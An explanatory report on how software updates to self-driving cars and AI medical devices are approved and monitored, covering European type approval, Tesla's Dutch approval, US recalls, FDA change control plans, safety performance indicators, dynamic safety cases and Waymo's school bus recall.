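At Waymo and Aurora, senior leaders decide whether to release an update. They may also need a regulator's permission, depending on where the cars drive and what the update changes. In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it, and the manufacturer must go back to that authority for some updates. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and regulators intervene afterwards. US rules for medical devices let a company get permission for future changes when it first applies to sell the product.

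### Which updates need permission in Europe

Europe regulates vehicles through type approval. An authority such as the Dutch RDW checks a vehicle type against many separate regulations, each covering a system such as the brakes or the steering. A later update could leave the car running software that nobody has checked against those regulations.

UN Regulation 156 took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). It covers software updates made in a workshop as well as wireless ones, as the software company itemis notes. The authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. A manufacturer that passes gets a certificate for up to three years, which RDW can withdraw early, according to RDW's *Software updates*.

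For each update, the manufacturer then has to work out which other systems depend on the changed software, whether the update affects anything the authority approved, and whether it adds or alters a function. This is change impact analysis with legal consequences. Some invented updates show how the sorting might go:

| Update | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| A new layout for the music player | A record |
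| Tidier steering code that steers exactly as before | A record, with the reasons why the approval still holds |
| Lane-keeping at speeds above the approved range | An extension of the approval |
| Hands-free steering that existing rules do not allow | A new approval, with an exemption from those rules |

The record must include the update's purpose, the vehicles it is for, the systems it affects and the software configuration before and after. The manufacturer must also tell owners about the update and ensure that a failed wireless installation leaves the vehicle with its old software or in a safe state.

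The weak point is that the manufacturer classifies its own changes. An engineer could in good faith have classified the invented shuttle's retrained pedestrian detector as a change that needed only a record. An audit of the company's procedures would catch this only if the auditors happened to examine that decision and knew about the tracker. A UN working group has a mandate to consider a common classification of updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation.

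#### Identification numbers

Manufacturers use an identifier called the RXSWIN to link a car's software to its approvals. The testing company UL explains that the identifier for steering software begins with "RX79" because steering comes under UN Regulation 79. Inspectors can read the identifier from the car electronically.

Regulation 156 requires a new software identification number only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so several releases can share one. UL advises manufacturers to use a unique number for each software version. Unique numbers would be much more useful for field evidence, because a shared number doesn't identify which release a car was running when it crashed.

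The UN's vehicle-rules forum has since adopted an amended version of the regulation by 42 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. A GlobalAutoRegs summary of a paper on interpreting the regulation says that a manufacturer updating registered cars must assign a number to every approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no software updates for the system concerned.

Even after an update is approved, national law decides what owners may change on a car that is already registered. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise these laws so that manufacturers could send approval-relevant updates to existing cars. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, concluded in June 2026 that most existing Teslas would need no inspection after receiving the company's new driving system, because the approval authority had already assessed a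 car with that system installed.

### Driverless vehicles

For driverless vehicles, EU regulation 2022/1426 adds duties that last as long as the vehicles are in use. The manufacturer must run a safety management system (a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks), which an authority audits. The manufacturer must also report safety-critical events promptly and submit regular summaries of how the vehicles have performed. The EU initially limited approvals under the regulation to small production runs.

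The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the forum adopted in June 2026, imposes similar duties and also requires a safety case. The authority audits the safety management system, assesses the safety case and tests the vehicle. After approval, the company has to monitor its vehicles and report what it finds, so the authority can compare the claims in the safety case with what happens on the road. A change to an approved vehicle type goes back to the authority, which decides whether extending the existing approval is enough.

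The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the treaty behind these rules, countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so this one could not take effect before the last week of December.

Neither regulation has a formula for how much of an old release's record counts towards a new release. A company could argue to the authority that the new release is no worse than the old one, but the authority would have to judge whether 90% confidence in an improvement was justified.

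### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

The most closely watched European approval is for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The driver must watch the road at all times, so the system falls under the rules for driver assistance. Jakobi writes in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that it does not fully comply with the relevant regulation, UN Regulation 171, partly because it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on many kinds of road.

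Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as the current requirements demand. On 10 April 2026, RDW granted an approval valid only in the Netherlands. By 1 December, eleven other EU countries had accepted the system, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). Finland was one of them, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026).

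A committee of member states is due to vote on 15 December on EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted driving technology. Tesla needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France opposed an earlier version but now plans to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

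Jakobi reports that the national approvals lapse after six months if the committee rejects the system. RDW had earlier said the Dutch approval would survive a lost vote, but Article 39 provides for the authority to revoke it.

#### The evidence RDW used

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a comparison between test cars that used the system in Europe and recent European Teslas without it. The assessment drew on 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. RDW also did more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

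Tesla had also sent RDW a link to its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). One of their objections was that Tesla had compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and lacks newer safety features. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026).

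RDW's comparison with recent European Teslas avoids the problem of old cars, but it mixes two software versions. Tesla's trained staff drove the test cars and may have supervised the software more carefully than customers do.

RDW has become more cautious about what the evidence shows. When it announced the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In its later explanation, it called the system "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test and needs less evidence.

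That explanation also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not define a relevant incident or say whether the system was on for the whole distance. Even if it means 24 million kilometres with the system on and no major collision, the record is too short to show that the system does better in the Netherlands than it did on North American highways. At the rate Tesla reported for those highways in 2025, 0.118 major collisions per million miles, we would expect about 1.8 over that distance, with a 17% chance of none.

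As of December, RDW still reported no incidents that required it to intervene. NodoZone notes that the software may still have made mistakes, and that nobody had published how often drivers took over. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the good record is due to the drivers.

#### How later versions get approval

Tesla has to check any significant update to its self-driving software with RDW before releasing it, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). RDW also now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. Monthly reports suit a product that changes often, because a yearly report could combine several releases.

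Other regulators' objections were the first prominent test of this arrangement. The approved version let drivers set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Vimal (2026), in *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*, reports that Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed. On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved a version with the margin cut to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Jakobi adds that the setting returns to zero each time the car starts, that the system warns inattentive drivers sooner, and that all drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h.

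These changes restrict the old behaviour, which makes them easier to defend than a retrained network. But Tesla had told regulators that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. If so, the new cap could add a hazard. To settle the question, regulators would need data on the new version, such as how often other cars brake hard behind it, because the 24 million kilometres came from cars with the old cap.

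RDW seems to have examined Tesla's process for wireless updates less closely than it could have. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails, obtained by Reuters, in which Tesla objected to a meeting about the subject and an RDW employee replied that RDW did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". RDW may have been relying on the audit that Regulation 156 requires, but an authority that plans to judge each significant update needs to understand how the company decides which updates are significant.

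The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked in *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised* how RDW monitors the system's performance on the road, and how it had checked that the system would be equally safe in other countries. Traficom's concerns about Finnish roads included overtaking on bends and hills, and the time a driver needs to take hold of a moving steering wheel on a slippery surface. A Dutch record contains little evidence about either, so approval across the EU would widen the operational profile even if the software stayed the same.

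### The United States

No federal agency approves a car or its software before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, and it can release an update without asking NHTSA, the road safety regulator, as long as the car still meets them. The standards include few requirements for how driving software should behave, so the manufacturer makes most decisions about a release.

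NHTSA's requirements apply after a product or update is released. Its standing order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 systems, the most serious of them within five days. If a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, it has to tell NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. This is legally a recall even when the remedy is a wireless update. NHTSA can also investigate and, if necessary, order a recall. Waymo's school bus failures led to both an investigation and a recall.

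Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier driver assistance system, shows how slowly this can work. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, 28 months later, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update with stronger checks on whether drivers were paying attention. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

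A recall update can contain more than the fix. The release notes in Teslascope's *Update Rollout* describe a package for European cars that delivered a recall remedy along with instructions for the supervised driving system. If regulators found a problem with the driving software in such a package, withdrawing the whole update would also remove the remedy.

#### California's permits

California requires permits for autonomous vehicles that federal law does not. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment, and a second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses passenger services. A deployment permit covers stated operating conditions, so a company needs approval before an update extends driving to new areas or conditions. It may not need approval for an update that changes how the cars behave in places they already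 serve.

A permit also lets the state quickly stop a service. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars to change what the software does after a collision.

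### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorisation before a car can legally drive itself. The government must set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Once a vehicle is authorised, a named company stays responsible for how it drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw authorisation if the vehicle no longer meets the requirements. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, with pilot services earlier.

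China sorts wireless updates by what they change. Under a 2022 notice, a company can send out a routine update once it has filed it with the industry ministry. If the update alters technical parameters that the ministry regulates, the company must also show that the car still complies. Updates that involve automated driving functions need approval. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator tightened these controls and told manufacturers not to use updates to conceal defects. Chinese law therefore defines a category of updates that European manufacturers would have to identify through their own impact analysis.

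### Predetermined change control plans

Medical device makers face a similar problem when they retrain software that reads scans or monitors patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the company records why it didn't need one. If every retraining needed a submission, hospitals might wait months for each improvement.

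Since December 2022, US law has allowed a medical device company to include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. For devices that use AI, FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025 recommends that the company use the plan to describe its planned modifications, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those modifications without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

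#### A change inside the plan

A hypothetical program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The FDA has cleared it for adults, on X-ray machines from two manufacturers. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software for machines from a third manufacturer. Under the test protocol, the company must keep test images out of the training data and show with 95% confidence, for every make of machine, that the software finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs. The protocol also limits false alarms. The impact assessment identifies a risk that retraining could make the software worse on the original machines, so the company has to test those again too.

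On the new machines, the retrained software finds 57 of 60 collapsed lungs, or 95%. With so few cases, the lower confidence bound is only about 88%, so the update fails. The company retrains the software again and tests it on 300 fresh cases. It finds 285, which is still 95%, but the lower bound is now about 92%. If the software also passes on the original machines and stays within the limit on false alarms, the company can release it without going back to the FDA.

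The protocol should limit the number of retests, because a company that keeps repeating the test will eventually pass by luck. The fixed pass mark helps prevent many small declines from adding up to a large one, which could happen if each version only had to be nearly as good as the last.

#### A change outside the plan

The company then discovers that the software also works well on children's X-rays. It needs a new submission to sell the software for children, however good the test results, because the FDA cleared the device for adults and the plan covers only new machines. Lowering the pass mark to 88% would also fall outside the plan, since the FDA authorised the original test.

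After release, the company has to report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days. If it sends out an update to reduce a risk to health, it normally has to report the update within 10 working days. These duties apply even to changes that the plan allowed.

A plan like this suits software whose performance developers can measure on a fixed set of test cases. Software that reads X-rays is an example, because an X-ray stays the same whatever the software concludes about it. A car's decisions change what other road users do next, so its maker would find it much harder to write a complete test in advance. A car company could still use such a plan for narrower changes, such as making a detector work with a new camera, if it also tested the whole vehicle.

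### The cost of asking first and of correcting later

According to Lambert, RDW invoiced Tesla €365,000 for five months of work, and Tesla called this an "extremely high cost". Delay probably costs Tesla more, because a subscription to the system in the Netherlands costs €99 a month, Reuters reports, and if 40,000 drivers paid for one, each month of waiting would mean about €4 million in lost revenue. That gives a manufacturer a strong reason to press for a shorter review. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leaders would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether it started vehicle tests that month.

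Prior approval can also leave the public with less information. RDW says that manufacturers' commercial secrets prevent it from publishing everything it used, while NHTSA publishes much of the crash data it receives. But European regulators obtained the lower speed cap before the system reached most EU countries, without needing a series of crashes to justify it.

Delaying an update matters to road users when the update would have made the cars safer. The invented fleet of 3,000 cars drives 2.1 million miles a week and gets a new release every six weeks. Suppose nine releases in ten each prevent one injury per 10 million miles, and the tenth adds one injury per million miles until the next release replaces it.

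A four-week review delays each good release by 8.4 million miles of driving, which causes about 0.84 extra injuries per release, or 7.6 across all nine. Without a review, the bad release causes about 12.6 extra injuries in its six weeks. The review prevents more injuries than it causes only if it has at least a 60% chance of stopping the bad release. A review based mainly on the manufacturer's documents might not have that high a chance of catching a fault like the shuttle's, which appeared only when two components ran together.

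The answer also depends on how quickly the fault would otherwise be noticed. If the company withdrew the bad release after one week, the release would cause only about two extra injuries, and even a perfect four-week review would do more harm than good. If the fault lasted for 28 months, the time between the start of NHTSA's Autopilot investigation and Tesla's recall, it would cause more than 250 extra injuries.

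## Monitoring the new release and revising the safety case

The harm a bad release does depends largely on how soon the company notices it. Before the release, engineers therefore have to decide which measurements would contradict the safety case and how they will respond if they see them. UL 4600 requires such measurements and calls them safety performance indicators (SPIs).

### From a claim to an indicator

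A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) uses this definition to separate SPIs from ordinary performance statistics. How smoothly a car corners is an ordinary statistic unless a safety claim depends on it. "Camera 1 misses 1% of objects" isn't an SPI, because it has no threshold, and engineers can't set one until they know how many of those objects the other sensors catch.

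Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add the exposure over which to count. A company also needs somebody to watch the indicator and a response agreed in advance. Suppose the invented fleet of 3,000 driverless cars carries passengers, and a car sometimes moves off while somebody is still getting out:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | This happens at most once in 100,000 trips |
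| Measured quantity | Number of such events, from door sensors and cabin cameras |
| Threshold | Four events |
| Observation period | 100,000 trips on one release |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for drop-offs |
| Response | Review each event within a day; at four, stop the rollout and investigate |

The alarm counts trips on one release because combining releases can hide a higher event rate in the new software. If the last 100,000 trips include 90,000 with the old software, three events in the 10,000 new trips would not set off the alarm, although that is 30 times the permitted rate. UL 4600 requires companies to link indicator data to the configuration that produced it and to consider, for each update, whether the indicators need to change.

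### How often chance sets off the alarm

A fleet with a true rate of one event per 100,000 trips will sometimes have none in that distance and sometimes several. If events are independent, the chance of four or more is

$$1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) \approx 1.9\%$$

A lower threshold catches more bad releases but also produces more false alarms:

| Alarm at | False alarm, if the rate is exactly as permitted | Expected false alarms from 100 such indicators | Chance of catching a rate five times too high |
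|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events | 26% | 26 | 96% |
| 3 events | 8% | 8 | 88% |
| 4 events | 1.9% | 1.9 | 73% |
| 5 events | 0.4% | 0.4 | 56% |

An alarm set at two events can go off often even when a product meets a target of at most one event in 100,000 operations, although the target seems to call for that threshold. Denney and Pai set a threshold this way for aircraft that taxi themselves, allowing at most one sideways departure from the runway in a million taxi operations. Aircraft that exactly met this target would still exceed the threshold in about a quarter of all periods of a million operations.

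If a hundred independent indicators each raise an alarm at four events, the chance of at least one false alarm per period is 85%. If each of the 3,000 cars makes ten trips a day, a period lasts just over three days, and a six-week release will produce about 24 false alarms. These figures assume that every rate is exactly at its limit. If the true rates were half the permitted ones, the release would produce only about two false alarms, so a company that builds in some margin also gets alarms that its staff can take seriously.

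A longer period helps detect smaller changes. Over a million trips, the company would expect ten events at the permitted rate and could set the alarm at 18, with a 1.4% chance of a false alarm. It would then have a 70% chance of detecting a doubled rate, compared with 14% over 100,000 trips.

But a staged rollout to 300 cars produces only 3,000 trips a day, so the company needs 33 days to reach 100,000 trips and 11 months to reach a million. It can act as soon as the count reaches the threshold, before the period ends, but it still has to wait for enough events to occur. If the event rate is ten times too high, the fourth event comes after 13 days on average and the eighteenth after 60 days, when a release replaced after six weeks is no longer on the road.

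A company could use a short monitoring period for each release and a longer one that spans several releases. The longer one can reveal a slow decline, but it can't show that the newest release is safe.

Koopman and Kane say that a breach falsifies the associated claim, which is right if the claim is that something never happens. If the claim is about a rate, four events are strong evidence against it but could still be due to chance. They acknowledge that if the safety case allows one incident per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the permitted one, and engineers have to look at the whole fleet's history. The absence of events is even weaker evidence. After 100,000 trips without an event, the true rate could still be three times the permitted one, by the 3/n rule.

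### Dynamic safety cases

Indicators are of little use if the company treats its safety case as finished. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe the traditional view that engineers should rarely update the argument, since having to change it after operation means that it was invalid from the start. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a safety case that engineers keep revising while the product is in use. Its lifecycle has four activities, which they repeat:

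1. Identify where the safety case is uncertain, such as an assumption about traffic.
2. Monitor the product and its surroundings for data that bear on those uncertainties.
3. Analyse the data and update the confidence in the affected claims.
4. Respond by changing the product, its operation or the argument.

Denney and Pai later used this approach to look for practical drift, in which an organisation gradually uses up its safety margins. The operator relaxes a precaution to improve the service and, when no accident follows, relaxes another without noticing that the risk is growing.

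In Denney and Pai's example, a neural network steers an aircraft along the centre of a runway. If the markings are hidden, another part of the system has to switch the network off. The switch-off worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. The operator then decides to let the aircraft stray further before the switch-off, so that it can clear the runway sooner. Denney and Pai insist that the engineers keep counting failures by the old rule, because a new rule would hide the effect of the change.

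By the old rule, the switch-off fails in four of the next ten operations. Adding these to the test results gives a new estimate of

$$\frac{24 + 6}{32 + 10} \approx 71\%$$

Denney and Pai put this estimate, along with a higher estimate of how often the markings are hidden, into a model of the whole system. The predicted chance of leaving the runway sideways rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations. When the operator also delays emergency braking, it rises to 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the original figure, although no aircraft has left the runway.

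Ten operations are far too few to support the first of these increases. If the switch-off still worked 75% of the time, there would be a 22% chance of four or more failures in ten operations. The example's threshold of no more than two failures in ten would then produce a false alarm 47% of the time. The calculation also counts the other six operations twice, once as successful switch-offs and once as occasions when the markings were visible and no switch-off was needed. Correcting this would make the predicted increase larger.

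The example is still useful because it connects a measurement to the risk of an accident. If an indicator only turned red, engineers would know which claim was in doubt but not how much the breach mattered. Few organisations seem to have tried this. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases remain scarce.

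### Finding out what to monitor

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) use the safety case to decide what to monitor, whereas companies are tempted to monitor whatever their products already record. For each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, engineers ask what could happen in service to undermine it. They write each answer as a challenge, name the evidence that would show the challenge is true, and work out how to look for that evidence.

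Their example is the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. These are some of the challenges, slightly reworded:

| Challenge to the safety case | What to monitor | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse than required | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | A rate more than 10% above the test result |
| The car meets conditions that the tests did not cover | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
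| The test vehicle no longer resembles the cars in service | Changes to sensors and processors | Notice of any such change |
| The detector is not the one that engineers assessed | The software version running in each car | A version that nobody has approved |

Two of these monitors need no driving data. A change report or a version number can show that evidence is out of date before the car makes a mistake. For a product that changes often, these are probably the easiest useful monitors to run.

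The first monitor is much harder to build than it looks in the table. A detector does not log the pedestrians it misses, so the company needs another sensor or human reviewers to find them. The company also needs enough misses to measure a 10% change. If it expected five misses over some distance based on its tests, random variation alone would give a 38% chance of exceeding that number by more than 10%. With 1,000 expected misses, the chance would be only about 0.1%.

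In the example, the detector had performed comfortably better in tests than the safety requirement, so a rate 10% above the test result would still meet it. The trigger gives engineers time to investigate before the car becomes less safe than the safety case allows.

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method makes the choice of monitors easier to justify because each one has a recorded reason. The method does not help with a challenge that nobody thinks of. The engineers who assumed that the invented shuttle's detector would miss people only briefly might never have asked what would happen if the gaps grew longer, though a reviewer from another team might have. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy planned to have independent engineers try the method and to observe how well the resulting monitors worked in operation.

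### Indicators that check the indicators

A company that relies on SPIs is making another safety argument, namely that the indicators will reveal problems in time. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, write this argument out. Three of the four researchers work at Volkswagen companies. They divide it into three claims:

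- The company has chosen suitable indicators and keeps them up to date.
- It collects and analyses breaches promptly.
- It responds well enough to prevent harm.

The first claim requires both lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators are meant to give earlier warning, for instance by counting unexpected activations of a backup system. UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone and strongly recommends checking whether leading indicators correctly predicted later harm.

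Ratiu and colleagues then attack their own argument with eleven challenges. One is that no set of indicators can cover everything a complex system might meet on the road. Another is that a leading indicator may give its warning too late for anyone to act. To detect such failures, they propose eight meta-indicators, which monitor the monitoring. Four of them look for these signs:

- A crash or other loss occurs, but none of the indicators for the lower-level claims has been breached. The early warning failed.
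- An indicator is breached again before staff have finished analysing the previous breach. The team can't keep up, and the company should restrict operation immediately.
- Staff can't find the cause of a breach. The cars need to record more diagnostic data.
- The same indicator is breached again after the company has responded. The response didn't work.

The first of these can reveal a gap only after harm has occurred. The second would itself produce false alarms. A company with 24 false alarms every six weeks could fall behind on its analysis even if its cars met every claim, and restricting the service would then be the wrong response. Ratiu and colleagues describe their work as an initial step and had not yet tested the meta-indicators.

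### Updating confidence while the car drives

A simple indicator has only two states. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, want each claim to have a confidence value that rises slowly while things go well and drops at once when they don't. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the three are

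$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. It shrinks as observations accumulate, whether they are good or bad.

Herd and Heinemann's example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand because the test images might not be good enough.

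While the car drives, the indicator checks ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a failure if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The update first adds the new successes and failures to the old ones. Then, as a penalty, it moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest ten frames.

Suppose one frame in ten fails. Those ten frames give a disbelief of 1/12. Without the uncertainty added by hand, adding the counts hardly changes the belief in the claim, which stays at 0.956. The penalty then moves a twelfth of it:

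$$0.956 \times \tfrac{11}{12} \approx 0.876$$

A single bad frame therefore has about the same effect as 195 more missed cones in the original tests, and the network would need about 4,400 good frames to regain its old score. Herd and Heinemann chose this deliberately because they want a violation to have an immediate effect, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating would barely change the score.

They tried the method in a driving simulator. In one scene, some cones hid others from the camera, the network missed several, and belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short night drive left more uncertainty because it supplied fewer frames. The score moved as designed, but they didn't test whether a low score predicts accidents or whether acting on the score prevents them.

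The simulator also supplied the position of every cone, but a real car has no such record to show which cones it has missed. The method assumes that each group of ten frames is independent of the next, but a car waiting beside the same cones for a minute would record hundreds of nearly identical frames. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax this assumption.

The chosen threshold could also hide a large drop in performance. The network missed only 4% of the cones in the tests, but if it missed 40% in every frame, it would never breach the indicator, and belief in the claim would keep rising.

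### Information or false precision

A confidence score can be useful if it shows how much evidence supports it. In *CUBICS* (2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp apply subjective logic to a network that detects people in road images. The network found 65% of the people in the whole test set, and there is almost no uncertainty in that figure. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 out of 22. For those conditions, their method estimates a detection rate of 25%, with about a thousand times as much uncertainty as the overall figure. An engineer can see from this estimate, but not from the overall figure, that the network may be weak in fog and that the company needs more data.

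The estimate for fog also depends on the starting assumption, ranging from 22% with a pessimistic assumption to 28% with an optimistic one. The test set had one example of a truck on a foggy night, which the network missed, and the method's estimate for such trucks is 33%. That number comes mostly from the starting assumption, so it would be more informative to report that the network missed the only truck.

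Such a number is also easy to misread. In the traffic-cone example, the belief of 0.956 is essentially the share of cones that the network found. It would be the same whether the claim required the network to find 90% of cones or 99%. The test results strongly support the first claim and practically rule out the second, so 0.956 can't be the probability that the claim is true.

Denney and Pai accept that people may reasonably doubt numerical estimates for very rare events. They suggest that comparing the current risk with the original estimate is a step towards answering those doubts. The comparison cancels some errors that affect both estimates equally, but it can't correct for having only ten new observations.

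A confidence score is probably most useful for deciding what people should look at first. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework that does this by reopening a claim for review if its confidence falls below a set value, such as 0.95. That value needs the same check for false alarms as any other threshold. Reviewers should also see the counts, the conditions and the software version, because a score of 0.94 could reflect one unusual afternoon or a steady decline. Little is known about how widely engineers have adopted such confidence methods, according to *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, a University of Victoria thesis.

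### After a breach

Suppose the new release is running on 300 cars and the fourth drop-off event occurs after 50,000 trips. At the permitted rate, the chance of four or more events in so few trips would be only 0.2%.

The company should contain the risk without waiting to find the cause. Ratiu and colleagues list responses such as lowering the cars' speed, closing off areas and, in the extreme, grounding the fleet. They say the time available depends on the size of the fleet and the increase in risk. Here, the company could stop the rollout and make the cars wait ten seconds longer after the last door closes. It could also return to the old release, unless that would bring back a worse fault. It may have to report some events to a regulator within days. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want the safety case to state any temporary restriction at its top level, so that nobody mistakes the restricted claim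 for the original one.

Engineers looking for the cause should first check whether the measurement changed. If the update also changed the door sensors, the cars may be counting events that they used to miss. If the increase is real, engineers compare the events. They might find that in all four, one passenger closed a door while another was still getting out on the other side. With the new release, the cars set off sooner after a door closes than they did with the old one.

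They then have to decide what was wrong:

- **The product.** The software should have checked the other doors. The company corrects it, and the correction is a new release with its own impact analysis.
- **The claim.** The safety case assumed that a closed door meant an empty doorway. If the old release relied on the same assumption, its good record may have come only from its longer wait. The company has to correct the argument as well as the software.
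- **The threshold.** The limit of one event per 100,000 trips might have been stricter than necessary, for example because the cars move off so slowly that nobody could be hurt.

The third answer is the most convenient because it only requires raising a threshold and ends the investigation. Practical drift also begins this way, so the company should accept this answer only for a reason that would have been just as good before the breach, and only with approval from someone other than the indicator's owner.

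Sometimes the investigation finds nothing wrong. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy let engineers answer a challenge with a recorded rebuttal, for instance that other sensors made up for the detector's misses or that the conditions were very unusual. A rebuttal based on unusual conditions needs a figure for how often they occur, such as once in ten years, so that the company can check it through monitoring.

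The fault may also affect other parts of the safety case. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose sorting the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then producing new evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones, starting with the claims that matter most for safety and the evidence that is easiest to replace. In the drop-off example, engineers would look for every other claim that assumes a closed door means an empty doorway, such as one about trapped clothing.

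Finally, the company records the breach, its cause, the decision and the reasons for it, and links them to the release and to the new version of the safety case. Loba and colleagues say that a product in service should never have an invalid safety argument. A breach can reveal that the argument had been invalid for months, so the company should also record which earlier releases relied on the false assumption. Otherwise it may later use uneventful trips from those releases as evidence for a release that no longer has the longer wait.

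## Waymo's school bus failures: an update that introduced a hazard

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. An American school bus flashes red lights at a stop and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. Waymo traced the behaviour to one software release, sent out a fix and filed a recall. A year later, NHTSA was asking whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew about had happened afterwards.

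### How an old function became dangerous

Waymo describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer notifies the agency of a recall. Waymo's software already had a function to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The failure then happened in three steps:

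1. The car stops, or slows to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing.
2. Using the new predictions, the software calculates that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The old function puts clearing the way ahead of staying still, so the car drives on while the stop arm is out.

Waymo does not say which prediction was wrong. Perhaps the new method expected buses to pull away sooner than they did.

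Nobody had changed the function that moved the car, so a change impact analysis limited to changed components would not have covered it, or the tracker in the hypothetical shuttle. The fault may also have gone unnoticed because most American schools close from June to August, so any road testing in the weeks before the release would have encountered few school buses.

### From the first event to the recall

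| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet is running it |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a hotfix, without waiting for the next scheduled release |
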